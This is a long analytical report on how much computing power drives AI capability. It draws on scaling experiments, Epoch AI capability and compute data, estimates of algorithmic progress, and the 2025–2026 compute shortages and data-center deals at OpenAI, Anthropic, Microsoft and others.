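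Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, found a similar connection in chess. They pre-trained models with 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, then trained them on puzzles with reinforcement learning. A model's loss after pre-training was a good predictor of its performance after a given amount of reinforcement learning, and models that had seen more games improved faster during reinforcement learning. Compute for pre-training therefore remains useful when developers shift their budgets toward reinforcement learning.

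It is less certain how soon the gains level off. Meta reports that Muse Spark improved smoothly on tasks it had not practiced. On its training tasks, its scores rose in proportion to the logarithm of the number of training steps, so each doubling of steps added about the same number of points. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared this logarithmic law with the sigmoid, which levels off. They trained one copy of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics and another on mathematics and code. Over the first 200 steps, both laws fitted almost perfectly. When they continued to step 350, nearly doubling the compute, the mathematics-only copy stayed closer to the logarithmic law, while the other began to level off.

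A logarithmic law cannot hold forever, because a model cannot solve more than 100 percent of its problems. But a test over one doubling of compute is little evidence of where frontier models stand, because their developers increase compute tenfold between generations. The public experiments are also small. Khatri and colleagues' longest run took 100,000 GPU-hours, which a cluster of 100,000 chips, the size OpenAI used for GPT-6 Astra, could finish in an hour. Khatri and colleagues did show that small runs can guide large ones, since a curve fitted to the first half of that run closely predicted the rest.

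### Longer reasoning at answer time

A developer can also use more compute when a customer asks a question, by letting the model reason at greater length before it answers. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) summarizes 2024 experiments by Snell and colleagues, in which accuracy rose with the logarithm of the number of reasoning tokens. If going from 500 tokens to 1,000 adds three points, then going from 4,000 to 8,000 adds another three but takes eight times as many extra tokens. Snell and colleagues also found that, for each kind of task, the gains from more tokens fall steeply past a certain number.

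Past that budget, more reasoning can make answers worse. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) documents models that reach a correct answer and then abandon it as they keep reasoning. In *Do Thought Streams Matter?* (2026), a study of Google's Gemini models describing video scenes, increasing one model's reasoning from 366 tokens to 718 improved accuracy only slightly. A different version that used 1,021 tokens did slightly worse. Video description may need little reasoning, so the limit could be much higher for a hard proof or a long programming task.

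Developers have found ways to loosen the limit. During training, Meta penalized Muse Spark for long reasoning. On some tests, the model learned to solve problems with far fewer tokens, then began to reason at greater length again and improved further. Meta also runs several copies of the model in parallel on one question, which adds compute without making the customer wait much longer.

Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the change from conventional to reasoning models was worth as much as ten times the pre-training compute. But pre-training uses compute once, while reasoning uses it every time somebody asks a question. A data center used only to serve customers can therefore make the models they use more capable, as long as it keeps running.

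### Whether compute limits the discovery of better methods

These curves all assume a fixed recipe. Developers also use compute to look for better recipes, and most research compute goes to experiments and other work outside the final training run. How much the experiments matter depends on whether researchers and compute are substitutes or complements.

Two inputs are substitutes if more of one can make up for less of the other, as when a delivery company short of large vans uses more small ones. They are complements if each is of little use without the other, like vans and drivers. If compute and researchers are substitutes, a laboratory short of chips can hire more people to choose experiments more carefully. If they are complements, extra staff achieve little until the laboratory gets more chips, because it already has more ideas than it can test.

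The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input, such as compute, can replace another, such as staff. Above 1 the inputs are substitutes, below 1 they are complements, and at 0 neither can replace the other. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates it from how the mix of compute and staff at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed between 2014 and 2024 as computing became cheaper relative to wages. Counting compute in raw operations, the paper gets 2.58, which makes compute and staff strong substitutes.

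They then measured compute by the number of experiments it could run at close to the size of the company's largest models. These experiments became more expensive as the models grew, even though each operation became cheaper. With this measure, the estimate was −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from 0.

The table shows the difference between the two estimates, using Whitfill and Wu's formula for research effort and assuming that compute and researchers carry equal weight and start in balance.

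| Change | Research effort if the elasticity is 2.58 | Research effort if the elasticity is 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Half the compute, same researchers | 27% less | 50% less |
| Ten times the researchers, same compute | 4.6 times as much | no change |
| Ten times the compute, same researchers | 4.6 times as much | no change |

If compute and researchers are complements, losing a supplier harms a developer more, because its staff cannot make up for the missing machines. Extra compute would not lead to new methods at a laboratory that already had enough machines for its staff. Anthropic says it has consistently been short of compute, so it is probably not in that position.

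The estimates are too weak to settle the matter. They rest on 27 observations, one for each company and year. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute at all four companies. This holds the number of frontier-size experiments constant, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The one-third ratio also looks doubtful, because Epoch AI later estimated that final training runs accounted for only about a tenth of OpenAI's research spending in 2024, which leaves much more for experiments than the ratio implies.

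An earlier study estimated that better algorithms cut the compute needed to reach a given level of language-model performance by a factor of 22,000 between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues undid the improvements in a small modern Transformer one at a time and measured how much more compute it then needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements individually cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and together they cut it by less than a factor of ten.

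The largest gain came from replacing an older design, the LSTM, with the Transformer, and it grew with scale. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach a fairly high loss, and 29 times as much to reach a lower one. Extrapolating the curves to the compute that notable models used in 2023 gives a factor of 352. Switching from Kaplan's recipe to Hoffmann's gives a further factor of 3.7. By this estimate, the two changes account for 88 percent, on a logarithmic scale, of the progress that Gundlach and colleagues could explain.

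If that is right, much of what looks like algorithmic progress became available only because developers trained larger models. A lab with little compute would have gained much less from the same ideas. It might also have missed them, because a method that is far better at large scale may look only slightly better, or worse, in a small test. Khatri and colleagues found cases of this in reinforcement learning, where small batches of problems did better early in training but worse later.

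Gundlach and colleagues' models had at most 29 million parameters, however, and the factor of 352 comes from extending their curves to runs many thousands of times larger. They may also have underrated the LSTM, since researchers have spent far less effort learning how to scale it. Their study stops in 2023, so it leaves out long reasoning and large-scale reinforcement learning.

Some evidence suggests that developers can use less compute for experiments. Khatri and colleagues chose their recipe from runs about a sixth the size of their largest, and Meta compared its pre-training recipes on small models. If small experiments reliably predict large ones, developers can test many more ideas with the same chips, and a shortage does less harm. But a sixfold reduction is modest, and the method works only for recipes that train stably.

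Whether research labor can substitute for experiments could matter more if AI agents do research, because agents would multiply the supply of labor. Agents also need compute to run. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats compute for experiments, for running agents and for training as three separate possible bottlenecks. If labor and experiments are complements, the supply of chips for experiments would set the pace of research once agents are plentiful. If they are substitutes, a developer could put more chips into running agents instead. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models how AI labor might replace human researchers but leaves limits on experimental and training compute for later work, so its results apply only where those limits don't constrain research.

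### From a lower loss to a more useful model

In these experiments the researchers choose the amount of compute, so they can be confident that compute caused the improvement. For the same reason, the experiments can't show whether the cloud companies' building gave developers compute that they would otherwise have lacked. Khatri and colleagues' curves would look the same whether Oracle, CoreWeave or the developer itself had built the data center.

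Loss also doesn't directly measure usefulness, which is what customers pay for. In the typical example from Jensen and colleagues' race model, performance grows with the square root of compute, so ten times the compute makes a system about three times as good. Under Kaplan's law, the same increase lowers the loss by 11 percent. These results need not conflict, because a small fall in loss could make a model much more useful, but we can't work out how much from the loss alone.

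There is some evidence that models with lower loss perform better on tasks. Hoffmann and colleagues designed Chinchilla to reach a lower loss than Gopher with the same compute. It averaged 67.5 percent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, more than 7 percent better than Gopher. Shen and colleagues' chess models with lower loss also played better after further training. But chess puzzles and multiple-choice questions have clear right answers, unlike much paid work.

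The connection is weaker for reinforcement learning, which improves a model at the tasks it practices and can make it worse at others. Cheng and colleagues gave a Qwen model and a Gemma model the same mathematics training. Both improved at mathematics, but on many other kinds of task one model got better while the other got worse. Extra compute for this stage produces predictable gains on the tasks developers train for, so its value to customers depends heavily on how well those tasks match the work customers want done.

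## The historical record: compute and capability since 2023

OpenAI's computing power grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, and the best AI models improved greatly over the same two years. Unlike the experiments, this record covers the models that customers use. But better methods, better data or more researchers could also explain the improvement, because nobody held them constant.

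The table puts the main series side by side. All the figures are estimates or compilations by Epoch AI.

| | End of 2023 | End of 2024 | End of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power available to OpenAI | 0.2 GW | 0.6 GW | 1.9 GW |
| OpenAI's compute (H100-equivalents) | 103,000 | 386,000 | 1,743,000 |
| All AI chips sold to date (H100-equivalents) | – | about 7 million | about 20 million |
| Best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index | 126.2 | 142.7 | 155.1 |
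| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue, as an annual rate | $2.1bn | $6.5bn | $30bn |

OpenAI's power supply grew 9.5-fold over the two years. Its compute grew faster because newer chips perform about 1.8 times as many operations per watt. On a logarithmic scale, about four-fifths of the growth in compute came from more power and one-fifth from more efficient chips.

The world's stock of AI chips about tripled in 2025, while OpenAI's compute grew 4.5-fold. According to Epoch AI, the computing power that chipmakers added each quarter rose roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The four hyperscalers and Meta owned 63 percent of the world's AI compute in early 2024 and about 71 percent at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate. To raise their share that much, they must have bought more than 71 percent of the compute added in between.

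### How the index puts models on one scale

Developers of AI tests, called benchmarks, have trouble keeping up with the models. Within a year or two, the best models answer nearly every question correctly, and the test can no longer tell them apart. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, addressed this by combining many tests into one scale. They assumed that a model's score on a test follows

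score = σ(α × (C − D)),

where C is the model's capability, D is the test's difficulty and α sets how sharply scores rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 100 percent. A model whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50 percent. If α is 1, a model one unit more capable scores 73 percent.

They then searched for the values of C, D and α that best reproduced 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. Some models were tested on both an old test and a newer one, which makes it possible to compare models from different years. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same method, rescaled so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 scores 150.

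The best score on the index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterward, according to Epoch AI. A later Epoch AI analysis separates reasoning models from earlier ones. Since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024, the best score has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models without reasoning.

Progress has been steady since then. A straight line fitted to the scores of the record-setting reasoning models up to June 2026 predicts a score of 165.3 for early September, with a 90 percent prediction interval of 162 to 171. GPT-6 Astra, released that month, scored 166.

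The acceleration in 2024 is less certain than it appears from these numbers. Ho, Denain and colleagues found a break in the same month, April 2024, after which capability rose 1.95 times as fast. But when they ran their detection method on artificial data with no acceleration, it falsely detected one 38 percent of the time on average. METR, a nonprofit that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, also found faster progress from 2024, which makes a false alarm less likely.

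Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared four measures and found strong evidence of acceleration in three. Those three rely heavily on mathematics and programming, where software can check answers, so developers can train models by reinforcement learning. Scores on the fourth, WeirdML, rose at a constant rate. WeirdML gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Researchers had only about a year of WeirdML scores from before reasoning models, so they could have missed a change. The acceleration may also have been smaller in work that is hard to check automatically.

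Whether progress has been steady also depends on the index's scale. *General capability*, an essay on an online forum, compares the index to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 need not be the same gain in ability as that from 85 to 100. Released models may also lag behind what developers have in-house. According to the website Globaia, METR assessed Anthropic in November 2026 and estimated that progress there had about doubled. The estimate uses Anthropic's own version of the index and includes unreleased models, so outsiders cannot check it against public scores.

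### What the parallel rise can show

Models have improved as compute has grown 17-fold. If they had not, it would be hard to argue that building data centers speeds up AI. Compute has grown exponentially while the index has risen roughly in a straight line, which fits the scaling experiments, in which each multiplication of compute brings a similar gain.

But AI companies also raised more money, hired more researchers and collected more training data. All of these would rise together with capability whether or not compute was the main cause, so three year-end figures for OpenAI are not enough to separate their effects from that of compute.

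Compute and capability match less closely year by year than they do over the whole period. The best score rose 16.5 points in 2024, when OpenAI's compute grew 3.7-fold, but only 12.4 points in 2025, when that compute grew 4.5-fold. New capacity worldwide grew fastest in 2023, a year before capability sped up. A lag of about a year is plausible, since companies need months to install chips and months more to train a model. But reasoning models arrived at the same time as the acceleration and explain it equally well.

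Comparing developers avoids some of these problems because it holds the year constant. OpenAI had the most compute at the end of 2025, followed by Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI. In the index data of 1 September 2026, Anthropic's best model led with 162.5, followed by models from OpenAI (161.7), Google (157.1), SpaceXAI (156.2) and Meta (155.2). The two rankings have a correlation of 0.6, where 1 is a perfect match. Ranking five companies at random would produce a correlation at least that high about 17 percent of the time, so this is weak evidence that more compute goes with better models.

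### Splitting progress between compute and algorithms

Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. If a developer has five times the compute and needs only a sixth as much to reach the same capability, it gains as much as it would from 30 times the compute with its old methods. Researchers call the product of compute and algorithmic efficiency effective compute. Because the two factors multiply, logarithms give each one's share of the growth. The natural logarithm of 5 is 1.61 and that of 6 is 1.79, so compute accounts for 1.61 out of 3.40, or 47 percent of the growth in effective compute.

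Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train frontier language models has risen about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90 percent interval of four to six. Estimates of the gain from algorithms vary much more.

In *Algorithmic progress in language models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) produced the 22,000-fold estimate that Gundlach and colleagues tried to explain with experiments. They collected the errors of about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023 on standard collections of text. They then fitted Hoffmann and colleagues' formula for the loss to these errors, assuming that developers' efficiency improved at a constant yearly rate. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 percent interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is roughly a threefold gain each year, for pre-training only. They warn that researchers tended to introduce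 better methods and larger training runs at the same time, which makes their effects hard to separate.

They also compared pairs of models, such as a 2012 neural network and OpenAI's GPT-3, and calculated how much each factor had reduced the error. They used the Shapley value, a method from game theory that averages each factor's contribution over every order in which the factors could be added. By this method, larger models and training sets explained 60 to 95 percent of the improvement.

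Ho, Denain and colleagues used their benchmark scale instead. To measure how much a model gains from compute alone, they first looked for models of different sizes that one developer had trained with the same method. Only three families had enough data, all of them Meta's LLaMA models, with four models each. On average, each tenfold increase in compute added 0.39 units of capability, which I convert to about 9 points on the Epoch index using the scores of the two reference models.

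Attributing to algorithms all the improvement that compute could not explain gives a sixfold gain a year. The estimate is fivefold using only the first LLaMA family, fourfold using only the second and twentyfold using only the third. The full range of uncertainty runs from no gain to fiftyfold.

The highest estimate comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tracks the least compute any developer had used to reach each of several capability levels between 2023 and 2025. That compute fell by a factor of 16 per year for the median level, and by a factor of 60 in an average weighted by the writer's judgment. The writer expected a factor of about 20 for the following year, with an 80 percent interval of 2 to 200.

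MIRI's figure measures catch-up, the fall in the compute needed to repeat what someone has already done. It includes improvements after pre-training, such as reasoning, which partly explains why it is so much higher than the 2024 estimate. Developers may also have tuned later models to the tests, which would make the gain look larger than it was.

The table combines each estimate with fivefold growth in compute. The last column shows how far compute's share moves across the estimate's own range.

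| Estimate | What it measures | Algorithmic gain a year | Compute's share | Range of the share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | pre-training, 2012–2023 | 3× | 59% | 47–73% |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | benchmark scores of leading models | 6× | 47% | 29–100% |
| MIRI | catching up, 2023–2025 | 16× | 37% | 23–70% |

With MIRI's figure of 60 times, the share would be 28 percent.

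Fivefold growth in compute may be too high for this calculation because it describes the largest training runs, which have not always produced the best models. Most of the leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times GPT-4's training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). That is growth of at most 1.6-fold a year.

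Compute's share of recent progress depends on how fast training compute grew. Ho, Denain and colleagues found that the best models improved by 0.55 units a year. At their rate of return on compute, this required effective compute to grow 26-fold a year. If training compute grew fivefold a year, algorithms contributed a little over fivefold and compute's share was 49 percent. If it grew only 1.6-fold, algorithms contributed about 17-fold, and bigger training runs directly accounted for only about 13 percent of the progress up to 2025.

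### Compute hidden in the algorithmic share

All these splits count only the compute used to train each model, not the compute used for experiments that help developers find better algorithms. If OpenAI tests a method on thousands of chips and it halves the compute needed to train the next model, these splits attribute the entire saving to algorithms.

Nobody has measured how much of the algorithmic gain depends on compute in this way. If half of it did, compute's share of the progress would rise from 59 to 80 percent for the lowest estimate of algorithmic gain, from 47 to 74 percent for the middle one and from 37 to 68 percent for the highest, a majority in every case. Half could easily be too high, since researchers also had to think of the methods before they could test them.

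The algorithmic share also includes gains from other uses of compute. Reasoning models use more compute each time they answer a question, which raises their test scores without adding to their training compute. Developers also use large models to write training data for smaller ones. The smaller models then look very efficient because the calculation leaves out the compute behind the larger ones. For this reason, Ho, Denain and colleagues excluded models they knew had been trained on another model's answers, a technique called distillation.

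Gundlach and colleagues also argue that estimates of algorithmic progress depend on the design used as the starting point. In one example, developers train ever larger Transformers that all use the same mixture-of-experts design, in which only part of the network works on each token. The algorithmic advantage of these models over the older LSTM design grows by about 63 percent a year, because the Transformer's lead widens with scale, but their advantage over an ordinary Transformer stays at about twofold. A calculation that starts from the LSTM would therefore show rapid algorithmic progress even though the developers only bought more compute.

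Gundlach and colleagues infer that limits on compute would also slow algorithmic progress, although they did not study reinforcement learning. Most of the possible errors in the standard split between compute and algorithms understate the role of compute. The split credits algorithms with gains from experiments, answer-time reasoning, distillation and scale that developers could not have made without a lot of compute.

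### GPT-5 and GPT-4.5

OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 and GPT-5 in August. GPT-5 scored 150.0 on the index, 12.4 points more than GPT-4.5, although Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI very likely used less compute to train it. Each earlier generation of GPT had used roughly 100 times as much compute as the one before.

Epoch AI attributes this to OpenAI finding a cheaper way to improve models. Until 2024, most developers spent about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on later training. New reinforcement-learning methods then made it worthwhile to spend more compute on later training. In Epoch AI's rough illustration, a developer that used to spend $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on later training could get the same performance by spending $20 million on pre-training and $2 million on later training.

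OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks it did not because, under competitive pressure to release a model, it lacked the time or compute for the necessary experiments, or lacked the training data. If so, a shortage of compute for experiments may have limited GPT-5 even though its final training run was small. OpenAI has not confirmed this account.

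The case shows that a more capable model does not always need a larger training run. It is still consistent with a link between capability and a developer's total compute, because Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's spending on research compute rose by more than half in 2025.

The saving was also temporary. Developers could multiply the compute for reinforcement learning without adding much to their total only because they started from so little. Epoch AI cites an estimate that this compute could grow tenfold every four months. At that pace, it would catch up with pre-training compute in about eight months, and further increases would then require much more total compute.

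Epoch AI predicted in September 2025 that GPT-6 would need more training compute than GPT-5, and probably more than GPT-4.5. A year later, Axios reported that GPT-6 Astra's training run was OpenAI's largest yet. Astra's score was almost exactly on the existing trend, so progress continued at its earlier pace. Whether it would have slowed without the larger run, which is the question that matters for the buildout, cannot be determined from the scores.

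### Open models that follow a few months behind

Some developers publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released one of the strongest, Kimi K3, in July 2026. It scored 157.3 on the Epoch AI index, higher than the best models from Google, Meta and SpaceXAI at the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro had passed that score a little over four months earlier, in early March.

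The lag has varied. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, reached a score that OpenAI's o1 had passed only five weeks before. DeepSeek's V3.2, released in December 2025, reached a level that OpenAI's o3 had passed more than seven months before. In cybersecurity, the best open-weight model trails the best closed ones by six to seven months, according to Epoch AI.

Moonshot has much less compute than OpenAI, partly because US export controls restrict sales of advanced chips to China. Its exact capacity is unknown, but Epoch AI thinks the five largest frontier developers probably have the most compute of any AI developers. If so, Moonshot had less than SpaceXAI at the end of 2025, when OpenAI had 2.8 times as much as SpaceXAI.

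A lag of only four months suggests that compute matters less than the spending totals imply. If a company with perhaps a third of OpenAI's compute, or less, can match OpenAI's models within months, losing a large part of its compute might also delay OpenAI by only months.

MIRI's estimate helps to show a weakness in that inference. Followers face an easier task because they know which methods worked and can train on the leaders' published answers. If the compute needed to match a given model falls 16-fold a year, a developer that waits 4.4 months needs 2.8 times less compute than the leader did. At 60-fold a year, it needs 4.5 times less. Moonshot's lag is therefore about what we would expect for a follower with roughly a quarter to a third of the leader's compute.

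The lag therefore measures how quickly others can copy an advance, and is weak evidence of how quickly someone can make one. If OpenAI and Anthropic had less compute, Moonshot might have fewer advances to copy, and the field could slow down while the gap between leaders and followers stayed at four months. A short lag would be stronger evidence against the importance of compute if developers with few chips regularly set new records. But in Epoch AI's data, every model that set a record between March 2023 and June 2026 came from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, the three developers with the most compute at the end of 2025.

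Meta's experience shows that compute alone is not enough to produce the best model. Meta had about a million H100-equivalents for frontier AI at the end of 2025, yet its best model in August 2026 scored 2 points below Kimi K3. It had only recently shifted its chips to frontier AI and reorganized its research, so its compute may take longer to have an effect.

### Revenue, orders and building in order of time

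The record also provides a way to test the objection that demand for AI causes the buildout. Epoch AI describes a loop in which better AI brings in revenue, the revenue pays for compute, and the compute makes AI better. The order of events gives some idea of what started the loop.

In 2023 the data-center buildout ran ahead of AI revenue. OpenAI reportedly took in $28 million in 2022, the year it released ChatGPT. During 2023 Nvidia's AI-related sales rose more than fourfold, according to Epoch AI, while OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue reached only $2.1 billion by the end of the year. Chip buyers were responding to ChatGPT's popularity and to what they expected to follow from it.

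The next two years fit the pattern less well. The two developers' revenue tripled in 2024 and grew more than fourfold in 2025, while the hyperscalers' capital spending grew at a fairly steady 70 percent a year.

The dates are more informative for 2026. OpenAI signed for 4.5 gigawatts with Oracle in July 2025 and for $250 billion of Azure services in October. In January 2026, the four companies in Fitzgerald's table forecast spending of more than $640 billion for the year, when OpenAI and Anthropic were earning revenue at a rate of $30 billion a year. Anthropic's revenue then more than tripled in three months, and in April it ordered several more gigawatts from Amazon and Google. By October 2026, the four companies' combined forecast had risen to $720–740 billion.

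The big orders came first, then the spending plans, then the jump in revenue. The January plans, made before that jump, already included about 88 percent of the spending now forecast for 2026. The revenue seems to have caused the later orders and may have caused some of the $80–100 billion that the companies added to their plans during the year. This sequence supports the hyperscalers' claim that they build to order. It also means that the developers' own revenue could not have paid for the construction when it began, so the work depended on companies willing to spend before the money came in.

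The 30 percent rise in rental prices in early 2026 also suggests that the hyperscalers had not built well ahead of demand, since spare machines would have given them a reason to cut prices. For at least part of 2026, supply could not grow quickly enough to meet demand.

Timing can mislead, though, because companies act on what they expect. If OpenAI, its suppliers and its investors all foresaw the revenue of 2026, the prospect of that revenue could have caused both the orders and the building, even though they came first.

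Economists often use a Granger test for such questions, which checks whether past changes in one series help predict another after accounting for the second series' own past. Anticipation invalidates that test too, and there are fewer than 16 quarters of data since ChatGPT's release. The revenue figures also come from scattered reports on irregular dates, and Epoch AI cautions against taking calculations from them literally.

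## Shortages, delays and pauses: what happened when compute was held back

OpenAI's compute and the best models' scores both rose after 2023, but AI companies' money and staff grew too, so the parallel rise cannot show how much compute mattered. An interruption in supply can be more informative. If a developer loses compute, or waits longer for it, for reasons unrelated to its research, whatever changes afterward is probably due to the loss or delay. Several of these events, which economists call natural experiments, occurred in 2025 and 2026, though in most of them something else changed at the same time.

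### The shortage of 2026

In the spring of 2026, demand for AI models exceeded their developers' computing capacity. Amodei told Anthropic's developer conference in May that the company had planned for tenfold growth, but that revenue and usage had grown at an annualized rate of 80-fold in the first quarter. He said this was why it had struggled with compute, according to udn's *算力跟不上需求 Anthropic成長80倍 執行長坦承「瘋狂」*. In April, OpenAI told investors in a memo that compute was "now a product constraint," as the newsletter writer taekim reported in *OpenAI Highlights Massive Compute Advantage Over Anthropic to Investors*. OpenAI had a reason to stress this, because the memo also compared its capacity with Anthropic's, which was smaller.

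The shortage affected the whole industry. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) summarizes an informal estimate that the number of tokens the world's chips can produce is growing three- to fourfold a year, while demand is growing about tenfold.

Rental prices rose too, but the sources disagree about how much. Epoch AI put the increase at about 30 percent by May. According to udn's *算力仍缺、輝達舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升* (2026), the market tracker Silicon Data found that the hourly price of an H100 rose from just under $2 in January to nearly $3 in August. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* and *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026) give figures from another tracker, Ornn Data, which the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz published. The cloud company Nebius also raised its list prices, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*.

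| Price measure | H100 | H200 | B200 | Period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon Data | about +50% | – | +10–20% | January to August 2026 |
| Ornn Data, according to Asianet Newsable | +35% | +160% | +120% | January to October 2026 |
| Ornn Data, according to *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* | +54% | +143% | +111% | January to October 2026 |
| Nebius list prices | +17% | +20% | +19% | one increase, 1 October 2026 |

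The two Ornn rows should match. Asianet Newsable reports that prices were 9 to 143 percent above what the chips would fetch if they lost value evenly over six years. The Russian article gives 9 and 143 percent as the smallest and largest increases since January, so it may have confused the two comparisons. The two extra months can't explain the large gap between Silicon Data and Ornn on the B200, so the best-supported figure is a rise of about a third to a half for the H100.

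In Ornn's data, H100 rental prices fell as much as 23 percent below their January level in the first quarter and only began to rise in May. *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* links the rise to the jump in token use that spring but notes that the data leave out the supply of chips, buildings and power, so they cannot be used to tell whether strong demand or weak supply raised prices.

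Anthropic ran short of compute because it had bought cautiously and demand then far exceeded its plan, not because anyone took machines away. That demand also brought in a great deal of money. The shortage therefore offers little evidence of what a developer would do if a seller withdrew, but it does help show what a developer gives up first when it runs short.

### Whether customers or research gave way

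The visible cuts affected customers. By April, Anthropic was metering use of Claude on weekdays between 8 a.m. and 2 p.m. Eastern time, according to Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch*. OpenAI set daily limits for one group of subscribers and shut down its video generator, Sora, partly to free up compute. Google had restricted free access to Gemini 3 in November 2025. Outages at Anthropic led some of its business customers to switch to competitors.

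Anthropic's research budget grew in the same months. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic spent nearly five times as much on training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026 as a year earlier. Meanwhile, the share of compute that served paying customers fell. This was partly because Anthropic earned $2.08 for each dollar of compute in the second quarter of 2026, up from $0.40 in the first quarter of 2025, so it could sell far more without adding machines in proportion. But a company that put customers first would have moved some of its research machines to them before imposing limits.

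Cuts to research are also harder to see than limits on customers, because customers complain about limits, but the public doesn't learn which experiments a laboratory has postponed. OpenAI publishes no accounts like Anthropic's, and it may have given up research on video as well as a product when it dropped Sora.

A rough comparison of OpenAI and Anthropic suggests that a smaller fleet doesn't quickly lead to weaker models. OpenAI bought compute more aggressively and had the larger fleet at the end of 2025, yet Anthropic's best model narrowly led the Epoch index at the start of September 2026. But Anthropic did lose customers. HotHardware's *Anthropic Inks Massive SpaceX Compute Deal Ahead of $2 Trillion IPO* (2026) reports that some users who had run into Claude's limits moved to OpenAI's coding tool, Codex.

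Anthropic's revenue grew about 2.5-fold in the second quarter of 2026 but by a little under half in the third, even though it had much more compute by then. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) suggests that demand for its products may be nearing saturation. The newsletter thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes the slowdown to a run of Claude releases that users disliked and perhaps a summer lull. Either explanation would mean that something other than compute was limiting sales by the summer.

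### Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft stopped being OpenAI's exclusive cloud supplier in January 2025. Over the next two months, analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen reported that Microsoft had dropped leases and plans for about two gigawatts of data centers in the United States and Europe. They attributed much of this to Microsoft's decision not to take on more of OpenAI's training work, and said Google and Meta had taken over some of the sites.

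The two-gigawatt retreat was slightly larger than OpenAI's entire power supply at the end of 2025, so it looks like a severe test of the replacement objection. OpenAI's supply still more than tripled that year. By March 2026, Oracle was running two buildings for OpenAI at Abilene, and it later supplied the machines that trained GPT-6 Astra.

A developer whose supplier disappeared without warning would do worse than OpenAI did when Microsoft's exclusivity ended. Microsoft kept supplying OpenAI and held a right of first refusal on its new capacity, and OpenAI promised it another $250 billion in October 2025. Oracle had already agreed with Microsoft and OpenAI in June 2024 to extend Azure's AI platform onto its own cloud, giving OpenAI extra capacity, according to Exame's *Microsoft encerra gradualmente acordo de nuvem para IA com Oracle* (2026). OpenAI had also begun to line up sites before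 the exclusivity ended.

Most of the leases that Microsoft dropped would have led to working machines only after 2025, so OpenAI's growth that year is weak evidence about the effect of losing them. Any effect should have appeared in 2026, when OpenAI was telling investors that compute limited its products. Those two gigawatts might have eased OpenAI's shortage, but the surge in demand would have strained its capacity anyway.

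Microsoft ran short of capacity within months. By October 2025 it was restricting new Azure subscriptions in Northern Virginia and Texas and expected to continue into the first half of 2026, according to Patria.cz's *Datová centra Microsoftu jsou pod tlakem. Kapacita nestačí ani po rekordních investicích* (2025). In July its finance chief, Amy Hood, had hoped the limits would end by the end of the year. Microsoft had added more than two gigawatts in twelve months but still lacked both AI chips and ordinary servers, and some customers moved to other clouds. In such a market, other buyers take the sites that one large buyer gives up, which supports the replacement objection for any single hyperscaler. It also means that whoever takes a site is no longer building somewhere else.

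### A rival's data center

SpaceXAI built Colossus 1, in Memphis, Tennessee, to train its own Grok models. In early May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of it, more than 300 megawatts and 220,000 Nvidia chips. Epoch AI counts it as about 300,000 H100-equivalents, a quarter of the computing capacity Anthropic had at the end of 2025.

On the day of the announcement, Anthropic doubled the five-hour usage limits on Claude Code, its programming tool, stopped reducing them at peak hours for two groups of subscribers, and raised the limits for software developers. It credited the new machines together with its other recent deals. This complicates the earlier inference from Anthropic's accounts that it would put a good part of any extra compute into research, because Anthropic announced that this large block, which arrived at short notice, would go to customers. The rental may still have let it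 serve them without taking chips away from researchers.

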